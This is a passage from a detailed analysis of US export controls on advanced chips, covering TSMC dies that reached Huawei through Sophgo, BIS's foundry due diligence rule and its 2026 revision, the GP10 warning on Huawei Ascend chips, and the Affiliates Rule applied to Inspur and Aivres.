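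TSMC also stopped shipments to Sophgo. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Halts Shipments to Chinese Firm Sophgo* (2024) relays a Reuters report, based on two unnamed sources, that Sophgo had ordered chips identical to the one in the 910B. Sophgo denied any involvement, saying in a public statement that it had never done business with Huawei, directly or indirectly (Clarke, *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find*). TSMC has said that it complies with the law and has not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020.

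Sophgo has ties to Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency mining equipment. Mining companies buy chips in bulk, so a large order from a related company might not have looked unusual.

In April 2025, Reuters gave a fuller account, again from unnamed sources. According to TechSpot's summary, Huawei gave its designs to Sophgo after sanctions cut it off from TSMC, and Sophgo passed them to TSMC for manufacture. This contradicts Sophgo's statement but not necessarily TSMC's, since TSMC may have believed it was supplying only Sophgo. The evidence for the match is stronger than the evidence for how the designs reached TSMC, because taking a processor apart can show which factory made a die but not who passed along the design.

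### How many dies Huawei received

PhoneArena's *Huawei's chip workaround could cost Apple's chipmaker over $1 billion* gives the two published estimates of how many chips were involved. One is that Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC. The other is that TSMC made nearly 3 million chips matching the design Sophgo had ordered, and that these probably went to Huawei. The larger number is an estimate of production, so some of those chips may have gone elsewhere or never worked.

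Government sources gave the lower figure to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The higher one came from Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation; TrendForce's *TSMC Could Face $1B+ Penalty in U.S. Probe* (2025) attributes it to analysts. Outsiders cannot check either number against TSMC's order books.

The reported size of a possible fine gives a rough minimum for the value of the sales. Reuters' sources said the penalty could be $1 billion or more, and the maximum is twice the value of the transactions. A $1 billion fine would therefore require sales of at least $500 million, or about $170 a die if there were 3 million dies and $250 if there were 2 million. If the fine were below the legal maximum, the implied prices would be higher.

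Huawei's newer Ascend 910C processor combines two dies, so 3 million dies would make at most 1.5 million 910Cs. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) identifies as the bottleneck in Huawei's production. The paper also describes stockpiles of dies, or "die banks", which would let Huawei keep building processors after TSMC's deliveries had ended.

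### Sophgo's listing and the investigation of TSMC

BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025, in a rule that listed 16 entities, 14 under China and two under Singapore. Verdict connects Sophgo's listing to the TSMC chips found in Huawei's processor. TSMC had already stopped supplying Sophgo, so the listing's main effect on chip supply was to keep Sophgo from taking its orders to another foundry. It did not affect the dies Huawei already had, and it would not stop a different, unlisted company from placing the same kind of order.

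The Commerce Department also investigated TSMC. In April 2025, *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation* (Cao, 2025) noted that it was unclear how or when the case would end. As of early December 2026, there is no public record of a settlement or penalty. More than 25 months have passed since TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, longer than either Seagate or Bosch went between its last unlawful shipment and its penalty.

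BIS could argue the case on either of the two licence requirements. Under the footnote 1 rule, it would need to show that TSMC was aware of at least a high probability that the dies were going to Huawei. The control on advanced chips would be easier to use, because TSMC needed a licence to ship any die to China that exceeded the 3A090 limits, even if it believed that Sophgo was the only user. Whether a die exceeded those limits can depend on when it was delivered, because BIS changed them in October 2023 after learning that some uncontrolled chips were nearly as good for training AI models as the controlled ones.

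### The foundry due diligence rule

BIS published its foundry due diligence rule, which also covers packaging companies, on 16 January 2025 and required compliance from 31 January. BIS based the rule on two facts that these companies can establish without trusting the customer: the manufacturing process, which the foundry runs, and the approximate number of transistors in the finished product.

Under the rule, if a foundry or packager wants to ship a logic chip made with a "16/14 nanometre" or more advanced process, BIS presumes that the chip falls under 3A090.a, the category for the most powerful chips, and that it is meant for data centres. The presumption also covers chips with non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon. The company must treat the chip as controlled, whatever the customer says about it, unless it can rebut the presumption.

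As published, the rule gave three ways to do so:

1. An "approved" or "authorised" company designed the chip.
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries in Group D:5, and attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. An approved packaging company packages the chip and attests to the same thing.

For products without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

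The foundry estimates the number of transistors by multiplying the area of the die by the number that the process can fit into a square millimetre, rather than by counting those in the customer's design. If a process fits 90 million and a customer orders a die of 300 square millimetres, the estimate is 27 billion, which is under the limit. If the packager puts two of these dies into one product, the total is 54 billion and the presumption stands. A customer therefore can't get round the limit by ordering a large processor in pieces and having them joined in one package.

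**Approved designers.** BIS began with a list of 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek. Because the US government has vetted them, a foundry may rely on what they report about a chip's performance. Other companies can apply, and an interagency committee considers their compliance record, ownership and ability to prevent diversion. A company cannot qualify if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, because BIS thinks such a company could be pressured to give foundries false information. A refusal does not create a new licence requirement.

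**Authorised designer** is a temporary status for companies that BIS has not yet vetted. They must be headquartered in Taiwan or in one of two groups of countries that BIS considers low-risk, and have no location or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. They must also give the foundry information about themselves and their chips, which the foundry passes to BIS every quarter with product names and quantities. The foundry also completes a vetting form, with questions such as whether the customer seems to be overpaying or has named a freight forwarder as the final destination. An unresolved "yes" counts as a red flag.

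The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) planned to end the general availability of authorised IC designer status on 13 April 2026. Its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026, giving companies more time to apply and BIS more time to process applications. After that date, a designer can be authorised only for 180 days after applying. BIS expected the extension to produce 20 more approved designers.

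The original list of approved packagers had 24 companies, including Amkor, ASE, Samsung and TSMC itself. Their attestation matters most when the foundry hands over bare dies and has no control over what happens to them afterward.

Under this rule, an order like Sophgo's would have needed a licence even if nobody had suspected Huawei's involvement. Because a Chinese designer could be neither approved nor authorised, the foundry could not have rebutted the presumption if the designer wanted bare dies for packaging in China. If the foundry or an approved packager had packaged the dies outside China, the foundry could have rebutted it only if the finished product stayed under the transistor limit.

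### The November 2026 revision

The rule of 19 November 2026, which also introduced new licence requirements for data centres and five transit countries, removed some of these options. South Korean reporter 이 (2026) explains in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that a foundry's or packager's transistor count no longer rebuts the presumption for some designers. The change affects designers that are located, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a Group D:1, D:4 or D:5 country (these groups include China and Russia) or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. They can now rebut the presumption only by being approved or authorised.

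According to 이, the change was meant to stop Chinese investors from setting up a disguised company in Southeast Asia, splitting an AI chip into parts below the transistor limit, and ordering them from a Korean or Taiwanese foundry. The 2025 rule counted the transistors on all the dies in one package together, but two separate packages could each fall below the limit. BIS says the change gives the government "critical oversight" of companies that use advanced chip production in third countries.

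The rules now restrict Chinese designers even when their chips are far below the transistor limit. A hypothetical company in Shenzhen designs a television chip of 100 square millimetres, made on an older process that fits 30 million transistors per square millimetre. The chip has about 3 billion transistors, a tenth of the limit. Under the January 2025 rule, TSMC could package it in Taiwan, attest to the transistor count and rebut the presumption. Since November 2026, that attestation no longer works for a Chinese designer, and the company cannot become an approved designer because its headquarters are in China. TSMC would need a licence to send the chips to Shenzhen.

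*TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules* (Morales, 2026) reported three days after the revision took effect that TSMC had paused shipments to Chinese chip designers. Morales lists chips for smartphones, televisions and cars among those at risk, and notes that the 16 and 14 nanometre processes are about a decade old. Those processes had been covered since January 2025, but in November a low transistor count stopped being enough to exempt a chip.

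### Is the presumption worth its cost?

The case for a presumption based on the product is that BIS does not have to know the customer's name in advance. When BIS listed 13 Chinese chip companies in 2023, a company that was not listed could still order from TSMC. To stop Sophgo's order by listing the company, BIS would have had to identify it as a risk before the dies left the factory. BIS listed Sophgo only after TechInsights had found one of the dies in a Huawei product. Under the presumption, an unknown company gets more scrutiny than a familiar one, and the foundry cannot defend a shipment by saying that it believed the customer's description of the chip.

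BIS still relies on company names, but it now lists trusted companies as well as forbidden ones. The system therefore depends on the trusted companies being honest and on foundries correctly identifying who owns an authorised designer. A Chinese buyer hiding behind a company in Taiwan might still obtain chips. The quarterly reports make this riskier for the buyer, because BIS would see the new designer's name and the quantity it was buying, and could then add it to the Entity List.

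The objection is that most chips made with these processes have nothing to do with AI, and that the burden falls on designers too small to have been on the first approved list. Small and medium-sized designers without approved status were reportedly the main users of the two transistor-count options. Nvidia and Apple were approved from the first day.

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that its changes would add 375 licence applications a year, at 29.4 minutes each. That comes to about 184 hours of work for the whole industry. But the estimate covers only the time needed to submit applications, not the wait for an answer, during which a small company with one product may have nothing to sell. It also predates the November revision, which removed the options that kept many ordinary chips out of the licensing system.

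The objection was fairly weak against the 2025 version. A lawful designer of television or car chips could avoid needing a licence by using the foundry's own packaging service or one of 24 approved packagers, although it might have to change suppliers. The objection is much stronger against the 2026 version, under which a designer in Malaysia with no Chinese owners has to apply for approval or have its foundry seek a licence, even for a chip far below the limit. The Sophgo case does not show that the 2026 change was necessary, because Sophgo was a Chinese company ordering under its own name, which the 2025 rule already covered.

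BIS could reduce the burden by keeping the transistor-count options for very small chips. A limit of 5 billion transistors, for example, would exempt the hypothetical television chip, and a buyer would need many more packages to assemble the same computing power. Companies can propose such changes until the comment period on the revision closes on 19 January 2027.

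## The 2025 warning against using Huawei's Ascend chips

On 13 May 2025 BIS warned companies worldwide that using advanced AI chips from Chinese designers could break US export rules, and it named three of Huawei's Ascend processors. Huawei already had the dies TSMC had made for Sophgo and was producing more chips despite the controls. BIS could not take the dies back, so it addressed the warning to anyone who might buy, run, finance or repair the finished processors. It relied on GP10, which it had used in a similar way against Russian aircraft three years earlier.

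### The aircraft list of 2022

Lichtenbaum (2025) writes in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* that before 2022, GP10 mainly mattered to companies that had reported their own unlawful exports and needed BIS's permission to deal with the goods again. Lichtenbaum is a lawyer in private practice and a former assistant secretary for export administration at the Commerce Department.

BIS began using the rule differently after Russia invaded Ukraine. On 24 February 2022, it imposed a licence requirement on aircraft and aircraft parts going to Russia. The requirement covered US-made planes and foreign-made planes with more than 25 percent controlled US content. From 2 March, a Russian airline could violate the EAR by flying a plane it owned or leased back to Russia without a licence.

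On 18 March BIS published a list of 100 planes that appeared to have done this. Each entry gave the operator, tail number, serial number and type of aircraft, according to JD Supra. The warning in BIS's *Commerce Identifies Aircraft Exported to Russia In Apparent Violation* (2022) covered refuelling, maintenance, repair and spare parts, and applied to "any person anywhere", including people in Russia. International Trade Insights (2022) took the ban to include financial transactions, even refunds of advance payments.

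The list made it much harder to claim ignorance. Before 18 March, a fuel supplier in Istanbul might have known nothing about a plane's earlier flights. After that, it could look up the tail number, and BIS could argue that a supplier who had seen the list was aware of a high probability of a violation. Lichtenbaum compares this to an "is informed" letter, in which BIS tells one company that a transaction needs a licence, though the list gave notice to a whole industry.

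Planes suited this approach because there were few enough for BIS to name individually, and it could find them from public information about flights. When operators re-registered planes in Russia, BIS added the new tail numbers to its table. Planes on international routes also need fuel, parts and mechanics at foreign airports, often from companies that depend on American business. BIS said that denying this service effectively grounded international flights from Russia on the listed planes. BIS had much less influence over domestic flights, which could rely on Russian mechanics and fuel.

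Owners also had a way to get a plane off the list. Several companies reported possible violations and asked for permission to move their aircraft. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) agreed because it wanted the planes out of the Russian government's control. An update published on 30 March 2022 removed 12 planes and added 73 (BIS, *Commerce Department Updates List Of Aircraft Exported To Russia In Apparent Violation*, 2022). In August 2022, BIS added the first 25 foreign-made aircraft, using the de minimis rule on American content (BIS, *Commerce Department Identifies First Foreign-Produced Commercial Aircraft Exported to Russia*, 2022). It also took action against several Russian airlines.

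### The guidance of 13 May 2025

In May 2025 BIS applied the same reasoning to a class of chips, advising that using any of them may fall under GP10. The guidance covers any chip that meets the 3A090 limits and was developed or produced by a company located in China, Macau or another D:5 country. It also covers such chips from companies elsewhere if the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places.

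BIS named the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as examples of chips to which it presumes GP10 applies. It said the list was not exhaustive, so a comparable chip from another Chinese designer could also be covered. Including the 910D was unusual, since a Bloomberg article republished by Advisor Perspectives (2025) still described it as a future model two months later.

The presumption starts from the claim that these chips are probably subject to the EAR wherever a factory makes them. BIS reasons that the designer probably used American software or technology, or that the factory used equipment derived from it, or both. It then identifies three points at which somebody probably needed a licence:

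1. The designer sends the design files to the factory.
2. The factory sends the finished chip to the Chinese designer or seller.
3. A company with a footnote 1 or footnote 4 designation takes part in developing or producing the chip, or is otherwise a party to the transaction.

Huawei has had a footnote 1 designation since 2020, so all three can apply to an Ascend processor. This is true whether the factory is in Taiwan or China, because BIS also counts transfers within China. If neither the designer nor the factory has a footnote designation, BIS can still cite the design files and the delivery of the chip. One unlicensed step is enough for a violation, and it would have happened before the first customer received anything.

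BIS tells anyone planning to deal in one of these chips to first confirm with the supplier that BIS authorised both the transfer of the production technology to the factory and the delivery of the chip from it. Ascend chips probably lack these authorisations, because Huawei's entry on the Entity List carries a presumption of denial for most items. BIS issues the licences, so it already knows which models are authorised, but the guidance leaves buyers to find out from the seller.

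The law firm Crowell & Moring concludes in *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* that the guidance "amounts to prohibitions" on using, selling, financing or servicing the named chips.

BIS made one exemption, saying it will not take enforcement action against anyone who obtains a chip solely for technical analysis or evaluation, such as destructive testing, to find out what an individual chip can do. This protects laboratories like TechInsights, but it would be a weak defence for a data centre that ran several hundred Ascend processors for a month before deciding whether to order more. The exemption is only a promise not to enforce the rule, and BIS did not describe it as a licence.

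### How the notice creates knowledge

Suppose a telecommunications company in Peru is considering an offer of 800 Ascend 910C processors for $20 million. Before May 2025, it could truthfully have said it didn't know how Huawei made them, and BIS would have had to show that something else had made the company aware of a probable violation.

The guidance makes knowledge much easier to prove. The EAR define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, and BIS has now told the public that every chip of this kind has a high probability of involving a violation. Once the Peruvian company's lawyers have read the guidance, the company can hardly claim it was unaware of the possibility. In Lichtenbaum's view, BIS has "effectively ensured" that the knowledge element is met, and a company that cannot show that BIS authorised the chip's production may be liable. The Peruvian company would therefore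 need evidence of licences it never held, and only its supplier could provide that evidence.

If Huawei replied that no licence was necessary, the buyer would have a legal argument but would still know that BIS disagreed. If Huawei did not reply, the buyer would be in a worse position, because going ahead anyway could look like wilful avoidance of the facts. The maximum civil fine for the purchase would be $40 million, twice the value of the transaction.

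If the company fought the case, BIS would still have to show that the company knew about the guidance, which would be easier against a multinational with a compliance department than against a small repair firm. BIS would also have to prove that a violation had actually occurred, since the company's awareness that one was probable would not establish that. For an Ascend chip, BIS could use Huawei's footnote 1 designation, evidence about the factory's equipment and its own licensing records. It might have less evidence for an obscure chip from an unlisted designer.

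The notice also affects companies that already have the chips. Hughes Hubbard & Reed (2025) advise that, to comply, a data centre would have to stop using them until the supplier confirms that BIS gave authorisation or somebody obtains it. A bank that financed the Peruvian company's purchase would also be at risk. A related provision, section 764.2(e) of the EAR, covers even negotiations to facilitate such dealings.

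BIS officials have gone further in meetings with industry groups. Lichtenbaum reports two examples:

- A company that exports any item for a third party to build into a server containing one of these chips could face enforcement under GP10.
- A company that updates software on a computer with such a chip would be servicing the chip, if the software supports the chip's use.

Lichtenbaum finds the legal basis for this unclear, because the exporter is arguably not using or servicing the chip that was part of the violation. This argument is strongest for ordinary server parts, because a firm that sells a cooling fan for the Peruvian company's servers does nothing to the Ascend processors themselves. The software example is closer to the text of GP10, which covers anyone who would "otherwise service" an item "in whole or in part".

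The guidance does not mention remote access. Huawei has offered foreign customers the use of its CloudMatrix 384, a system in China built from 910C chips. A customer that rents time on it is arguably using the chips without owning or receiving any.

### Smuggled American chips

GP10 also applies to an Nvidia chip that a smuggler has exported without a required licence. But Nvidia sells the same model lawfully to customers in many countries, so a later owner cannot tell from the model name whether a particular chip was part of a violation.

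| | Aircraft flown to Russia | Huawei's Ascend chips | Smuggled Nvidia chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected violation | Flying to Russia without a licence | Designing or producing the chip without the necessary licences | Shipping or reselling the chip without a licence |
| What alerts a later user | A tail or serial number on BIS's list | The model name | The history of the particular chip |
| Can the same model be lawful? | Yes | Only if BIS authorised the steps that needed a licence | Yes |

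If the Peruvian company also bought used Nvidia servers from a reseller, it would have to find out where those machines had been, and a false invoice might mislead it. Complete and accurate invoices tracing the Ascend processors from Huawei to Lima would not help, because the suspected violation took place before Huawei sold them.

BIS uses GP10 against smuggled American chips to keep computing power away from Chinese users, but its purpose with the Ascend chips is to keep customers away from a Chinese supplier. Lichtenbaum describes the aim of the Ascend warning as deterring companies from using Chinese-made advanced chips in place of American designs.

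BIS has also been stricter about Chinese chips already in use than about American ones. The 2025 guidance makes no exception for chips installed before it came out, whereas in 2026 BIS decided to leave certain installed American chips alone.

### The changed announcement and China's response

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) originally announced that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls, but it revised the announcement within days. The revised version, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), refers only to guidance "alerting industry to the risks" of using Chinese advanced chips, including certain Ascend models. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* noted the revision on 16 May.

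The change softened the claim but had little effect on the legal position. BIS kept the guidance, which still addresses companies "in the United States and abroad" and still warns of fines and imprisonment. The original sentence had treated every use of the chips as a violation. The revised wording is closer to the guidance, which describes a high probability of a violation and allows that BIS may have authorised a chip.

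China protested on 15 May, days after the two governments agreed to a trade truce in Geneva. Under the truce, the United States cut its tariffs on Chinese goods from 145 to 30 percent, and China reduced its own to 10 percent. On 19 May, the Chinese government accused Washington of undermining that agreement (Lim, 2025, *The U.S. is targeting Huawei’s AI chips*). China's commerce ministry said that the new wording did not alter the guidance's "discriminatory nature", according to MLex's *China slams US chip export rules as 'discriminatory,' demands immediate correction* (2025).

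Two days later the ministry threatened countermeasures. It said that anyone who implemented the American measures, or helped implement them, might be breaking China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. That law gives the government broad discretion to punish companies for obeying foreign restrictions on China, as Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens ‘Legal’ Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* (2025) explains.

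An international bank with offices in New York and Shanghai could therefore be penalized by BIS for financing a purchase of Ascend chips, or by China for refusing to finance it and citing the guidance. The bank could reduce the risk by turning down the loan for ordinary commercial reasons, such as doubts about the borrower or the chips' performance. If companies do this, outsiders will find it hard to tell how many sales the guidance has prevented.

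### Ascend chips outside China

The warning's first public test came in Malaysia. On 19 May 2025 the deputy communications minister said a new national AI programme would run on Ascend chips, their first deployment outside China. Her office later retracted the remarks. Huawei told *Fortune* it had not sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia and that the government had not bought any. Huawei had also pursued a private deal there for about 3,000 chips, but the Malaysian government distanced itself from that deal.

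By July, Huawei was offering its older 910B chips, in quantities in the low thousands, to potential customers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. Bloomberg's sources said none of these offers had led to a final deal. Potential buyers in the Emirates had not shown interest, but one source described talks with the Saudi data and AI authority as advanced.

The guidance may have put some buyers off, but Huawei also had few chips to sell. A senior American official estimated that it could make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while demand in China exceeded a million. That estimate did not include the stockpile of dies from TSMC. Huawei was not ready to export the newer 910C, because it wanted to supply Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips. The Gulf states also had reason to hesitate because they had recently made deals for well over a million Nvidia and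 AMD chips.

American officials drew different conclusions from Huawei's small offers. Some wanted to approve sales of American chips to the Gulf quickly, before Huawei could win customers and later ship them larger volumes. Others thought the United States had time to insist on stronger security conditions, because Huawei was offering only a few thousand older chips.

Huawei's ambitions had grown by 2026. In June the head of its cloud business in Latin America said the company was considering deploying Ascend chips there (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). Huawei was also competing to build an AI data centre for the Egyptian government, and the Trump administration responded by working on a rival bid, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Сизов (2026), *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри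 попередження США*.

Malaysia then returned to the idea it had dropped. In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that the government was seriously considering the 910C for a sovereign AI project worth 2 billion ringgit ($494 million). State-linked Telekom Malaysia manages the project, according to Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*. The purchase would be the first known case of a foreign government choosing Chinese AI processors over American ones. No supplier decision had been announced as of 8 September, according to *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* (Wang, 2026).

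The 910C is one of the three models that BIS named, but the warning had not been enough to make the Malaysian government rule it out. One person familiar with the government's discussions told Bloomberg that the government regarded the choice as purely commercial.

### Guidance in place of a rule

BIS set out its presumption in a three-page document on its website and did not amend the EAR. A critic can fairly object that this lets an agency change the legal position of companies worldwide without formal rulemaking.

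A dispute over another part of the same announcement shows how the argument might go. On 13 May 2025 BIS also said it would stop enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden administration measure that would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the announcement was itself a rule. In May 2026 the GAO concluded that the non-enforcement policy was a rule and that BIS should have submitted it to Congress before it took effect (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026).

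The GAO left the GP10 guidance out of its decision. But the definition of a rule it applied includes general statements with future effect that "implement, interpret, or prescribe law or policy". The guidance applies to everyone, concerns future dealings and interprets GP10, so there is a good argument that it meets the definition too.

Winning that argument might not help a buyer much. GP10 is part of the EAR and would still apply if BIS withdrew the guidance, and a company that had read the guidance would still know its contents. Holland & Knight (2026) make a similar point about the practical effect of the GAO's decision, which cannot force BIS to enforce particular rules or licence requirements.

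A formal rule would be more useful for settling how far the ban extends. If BIS took comments, as it did on its 2020 Huawei rule, it could decide whether GP10 covers a cooling fan or a software update. Companies currently have to rely on what officials have said in meetings. The objection therefore applies more strongly to these broad oral interpretations than to the written warning about buying and using the chips.

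BIS could have put the presumption about Chinese chips into the regulations in November 2026, when it formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. None of the four changes BIS lists in its summary of the rescission rule concerns the presumption.

### Use inside China

Most Ascend chips stay in China. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek reportedly uses them for inference, or running trained models. By BIS's reasoning, a Chinese company may be breaking American law by using an Ascend chip in its own data centre, even if it has no dealings outside China.

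The commentator Arnaud Bertrand objected that this would make a Chinese company with "zero relations to the US" criminally liable for buying Huawei's chips, as The Deep Dive reports. China's commerce ministry argued that the United States was abusing export controls and breaching international law.

BIS would answer that its jurisdiction depends on the item, not on the user's nationality or location. It took this position in 2022 when it warned that people inside Russia could not service the listed aircraft. It also relied on the origin of the goods in its cases against Seagate and Bosch, but both companies settled, and they had much more to lose in the United States than a Chinese company with no business there.

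Bertrand overstates the criminal risk, because prosecutors would have to prove that the buyer acted wilfully. The objection to civil jurisdiction is harder to dismiss, because the definition of knowledge is broad and GP10 has no exception for using an item in the country where it was made.

In practice, BIS has little power over a Chinese user of the chips that operates only in China. It can deny the company American goods or put it on the Entity List, but it cannot inspect a data centre in Shenzhen or easily collect a fine from its owner. China's threat of countermeasures gives the owner another reason not to cooperate. The guidance is more likely to influence Chinese companies with foreign subsidiaries, or with foreign banks and suppliers that want to keep their American business.

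### A warning without penalties

As of early December 2026, nearly 19 months after BIS published the guidance, no penalty under it has become public, and neither has any update to the list of three chip models, although BIS promised to update it as needed. By contrast, BIS revised the aircraft list after 12 days. BIS says it also acted against three Russian airlines after publishing that list, and the total had reached five airlines by the time the list included 157 planes.

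BIS may not have abandoned the guidance, even though it has issued no penalties. It took years to penalise Seagate and Bosch, and it may also have had few suitable cases because Huawei had hardly any chips to export in 2025. The chip list also needs less updating than the aircraft list because BIS's warning already covers any new Chinese chip that meets the 3A090 limits.

A warning can work without a penalty if its recipients have enough to lose, as Micron's prompt withdrawal from sales to Huawei showed in 2020. An international bank or cloud company would probably be just as cautious about Ascend chips, especially once its lawyers had advised that the guidance amounted to a prohibition. Malaysia's retraction in May 2025 is weaker evidence because, although it came only a few days after the warning, Huawei said it had sold no chips for the deployment the minister had announced.

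Governments are harder to deter. BIS would risk a diplomatic dispute if it penalised a friendly country's national AI project, and it is harder to threaten a ministry than a manufacturer with the loss of export privileges. In Egypt, the United States responded to Huawei with a competing offer, which may be more effective than a fine because it gives the buyer an alternative to the Ascend chips.

If Malaysia buys the 910C and faces no consequences, other governments will have a reason to take the warning less seriously. BIS could respond without bringing a GP10 case. Since 19 November 2026, Malaysian companies such as Telekom Malaysia have needed an American licence to receive advanced Nvidia chips, and BIS could refuse one to a company that chooses Huawei.

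## Inspur's subsidiaries and the 50 percent ownership rule

BIS listed Inspur Group, a Chinese server maker, in March 2023, but the listing did not cover its subsidiaries. BIS listed six of them two years later. In September 2025, BIS tried to close this gap with the Affiliates Rule, which extended every listing to foreign companies in which listed parties own at least half the shares. The rule was in force for six weeks before the United States suspended it as part of a trade agreement with China.

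### Two years between the parent and its subsidiaries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List* (2023) added Inspur Group on 2 March 2023 for acquiring or trying to acquire American goods in support of China's military modernisation. The entry covered all items subject to the EAR, set a presumption of denial for licence applications, and carried a footnote 4 designation.

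At that time BIS used a "legally distinct" test to decide which parts of a company a listing covered. A branch office is legally part of its company, so a listing covered the company's branches in the same country, whatever name they used. A subsidiary is a separate legal person even if the parent owns every share, so BIS had to list it separately. A listing usually didn't cover branches in other countries either. If a company listed under China had a sales office in Malaysia, a supplier could sell to that office without a licence, unless BIS had also listed the office or there was information that the goods were meant for the Chinese company.

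After the 2023 listing, chip companies were unsure whether they could keep supplying Inspur's subsidiaries, according to Reuters' *US adds dozens of Chinese entities to export blacklist, including Inspur units*. They had reason to hesitate, because a supplier needed a licence if the goods were really for the parent. But a subsidiary buying for itself could still receive ordinary server processors and AI chips below the 3A090 limits without a licence. More powerful chips already needed a licence for any buyer in China.

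On 25 March 2025 BIS added six Inspur subsidiaries to the Entity List, five under China and one under Taiwan, for helping Inspur develop supercomputers for military use. The list had not previously required a licence to supply them. Each received a footnote 4 designation and a "policy of denial", which is stricter than the presumption of denial in Inspur Group's own entry.

The entry for one of them, Inspur Electronic Information Industry, contains eight aliases and 19 addresses, which gives some idea of the clerical work involved. Three of the addresses, at number 1036 on Inspur Road, Wave Road and Langchao Road in Jinan, look like translations of the same address, since Langchao is Inspur's Chinese name and means "wave".

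### Aivres and the Indonesian sale

Aivres, a server maker in California, was not among the six. Eastern Mirror's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech* summarises a September 2026 investigation of the company by *The New York Times*. After BIS listed Inspur, Inspur renamed its California business Aivres, which kept the same offices and staff. Between April 2024 and February 2026, Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology. More than $3 billion of that was servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are well above the 3A090 limits.

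Accounts of the investigation differ on where the servers ended up. Eastern Mirror reports that they went to Southeast Asia and then to China. Asia Times reports only that they went to Southeast Asia and ultimately served Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Alibaba, so those companies may have used them remotely. The location matters legally because moving a Blackwell server from Malaysia to China without a licence is a violation, and GP10 would then apply to anyone who knowingly dealt in it. Renting out the same server's computing power from a Malaysian data centre was generally lawful at the time, if the data centre's owner was not Chinese.

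*The Wall Street Journal* had traced one order in more detail in November 2025. According to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*, Aivres bought 32 server racks from Nvidia, each with about 72 Blackwell chips, and the racks went to an Indonesian telecommunications company. The computing power was for INF Tech, a Chinese AI company. The chips are in China according to PC Gamer's headline, but in Jakarta according to Tom's Hardware's account of the same investigation. If they stayed in Jakarta, INF Tech gained the use of about 2,300 chips without importing any.

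The Entity List did not stop this sale, mainly because Inspur was connected to the seller, and the seller is not one of the four roles that trigger a listing's restrictions. The purchaser was an Indonesian company with no reported tie to Inspur. Nvidia's sale to Aivres was between two American companies, and selling goods inside the United States is not an export. BIS probably could not have solved the problem by listing Aivres, either, because the 2018 Act authorises a list of "foreign persons".

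Aivres would still have broken the law if it had bought restricted chips on Inspur's behalf. An investigator would therefore want to know who ordered the servers, who paid for them and whether Inspur took delivery. Four unnamed officials told *The New York Times* that the federal government had begun looking into Aivres's business, but it was unclear how far the inquiry had got. AIAIAI.FYI's *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips to two Chinese-owned California* (2026) notes that the government has not accused Aivres of wrongdoing. A Tom's Hardware report, reposted in APH Networks' *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, names Aivres as the source of the Nvidia hardware used by Megaspeed, a Singapore company that BIS listed in November 2026.

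### How the Affiliates Rule works

BIS published the Affiliates Rule in the Federal Register (2025), and it took effect on 29 September 2025. Under the rule, a foreign company automatically comes under Entity List restrictions if listed parties own 50 percent or more of it. BIS does not have to name the company or show that it has done anything. BIS took the 50 percent test from the Treasury, which has long used it for companies owned by people under financial sanctions.

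The holdings of all listed owners are added together. In BIS's example, one listed company owns 35 percent of a business and another owns 15 percent. Their combined 50 percent is enough for the rule to apply, even if the two owners are unrelated.

The rule also applies to indirect ownership. If a company restricted by the rule owns at least half of another company, the rule restricts that company too, and so on down the chain.

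When several listed parties own a company, BIS applies the strictest licence requirement and review policy that applies to any of them, however small that owner's share. If Inspur Group and its subsidiary Inspur Electronic Information Industry each held 25 percent of a firm, BIS would review licence applications under the subsidiary's policy of denial rather than the parent's presumption of denial. A licence exception is available only if every listed owner qualifies for it. Entity List footnotes work similarly. In one of BIS's examples, a 15 percent owner with a footnote 1 designation brings the company under the footnote 1 rule on foreign-made goods.

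BIS added a new warning sign, Red Flag 29, for sellers who know that a listed party owns part of a customer but not how much. The seller has to find out the percentage. If it can't, it must apply for a licence or find a licence exception that applies. If BIS finds during its review that listed ownership is below 50 percent, it returns the application with a note that no licence is needed.

As with the rest of the Entity List, a seller can violate the rule without knowing about the listed owner, although BIS considers the seller's knowledge when it sets a penalty.

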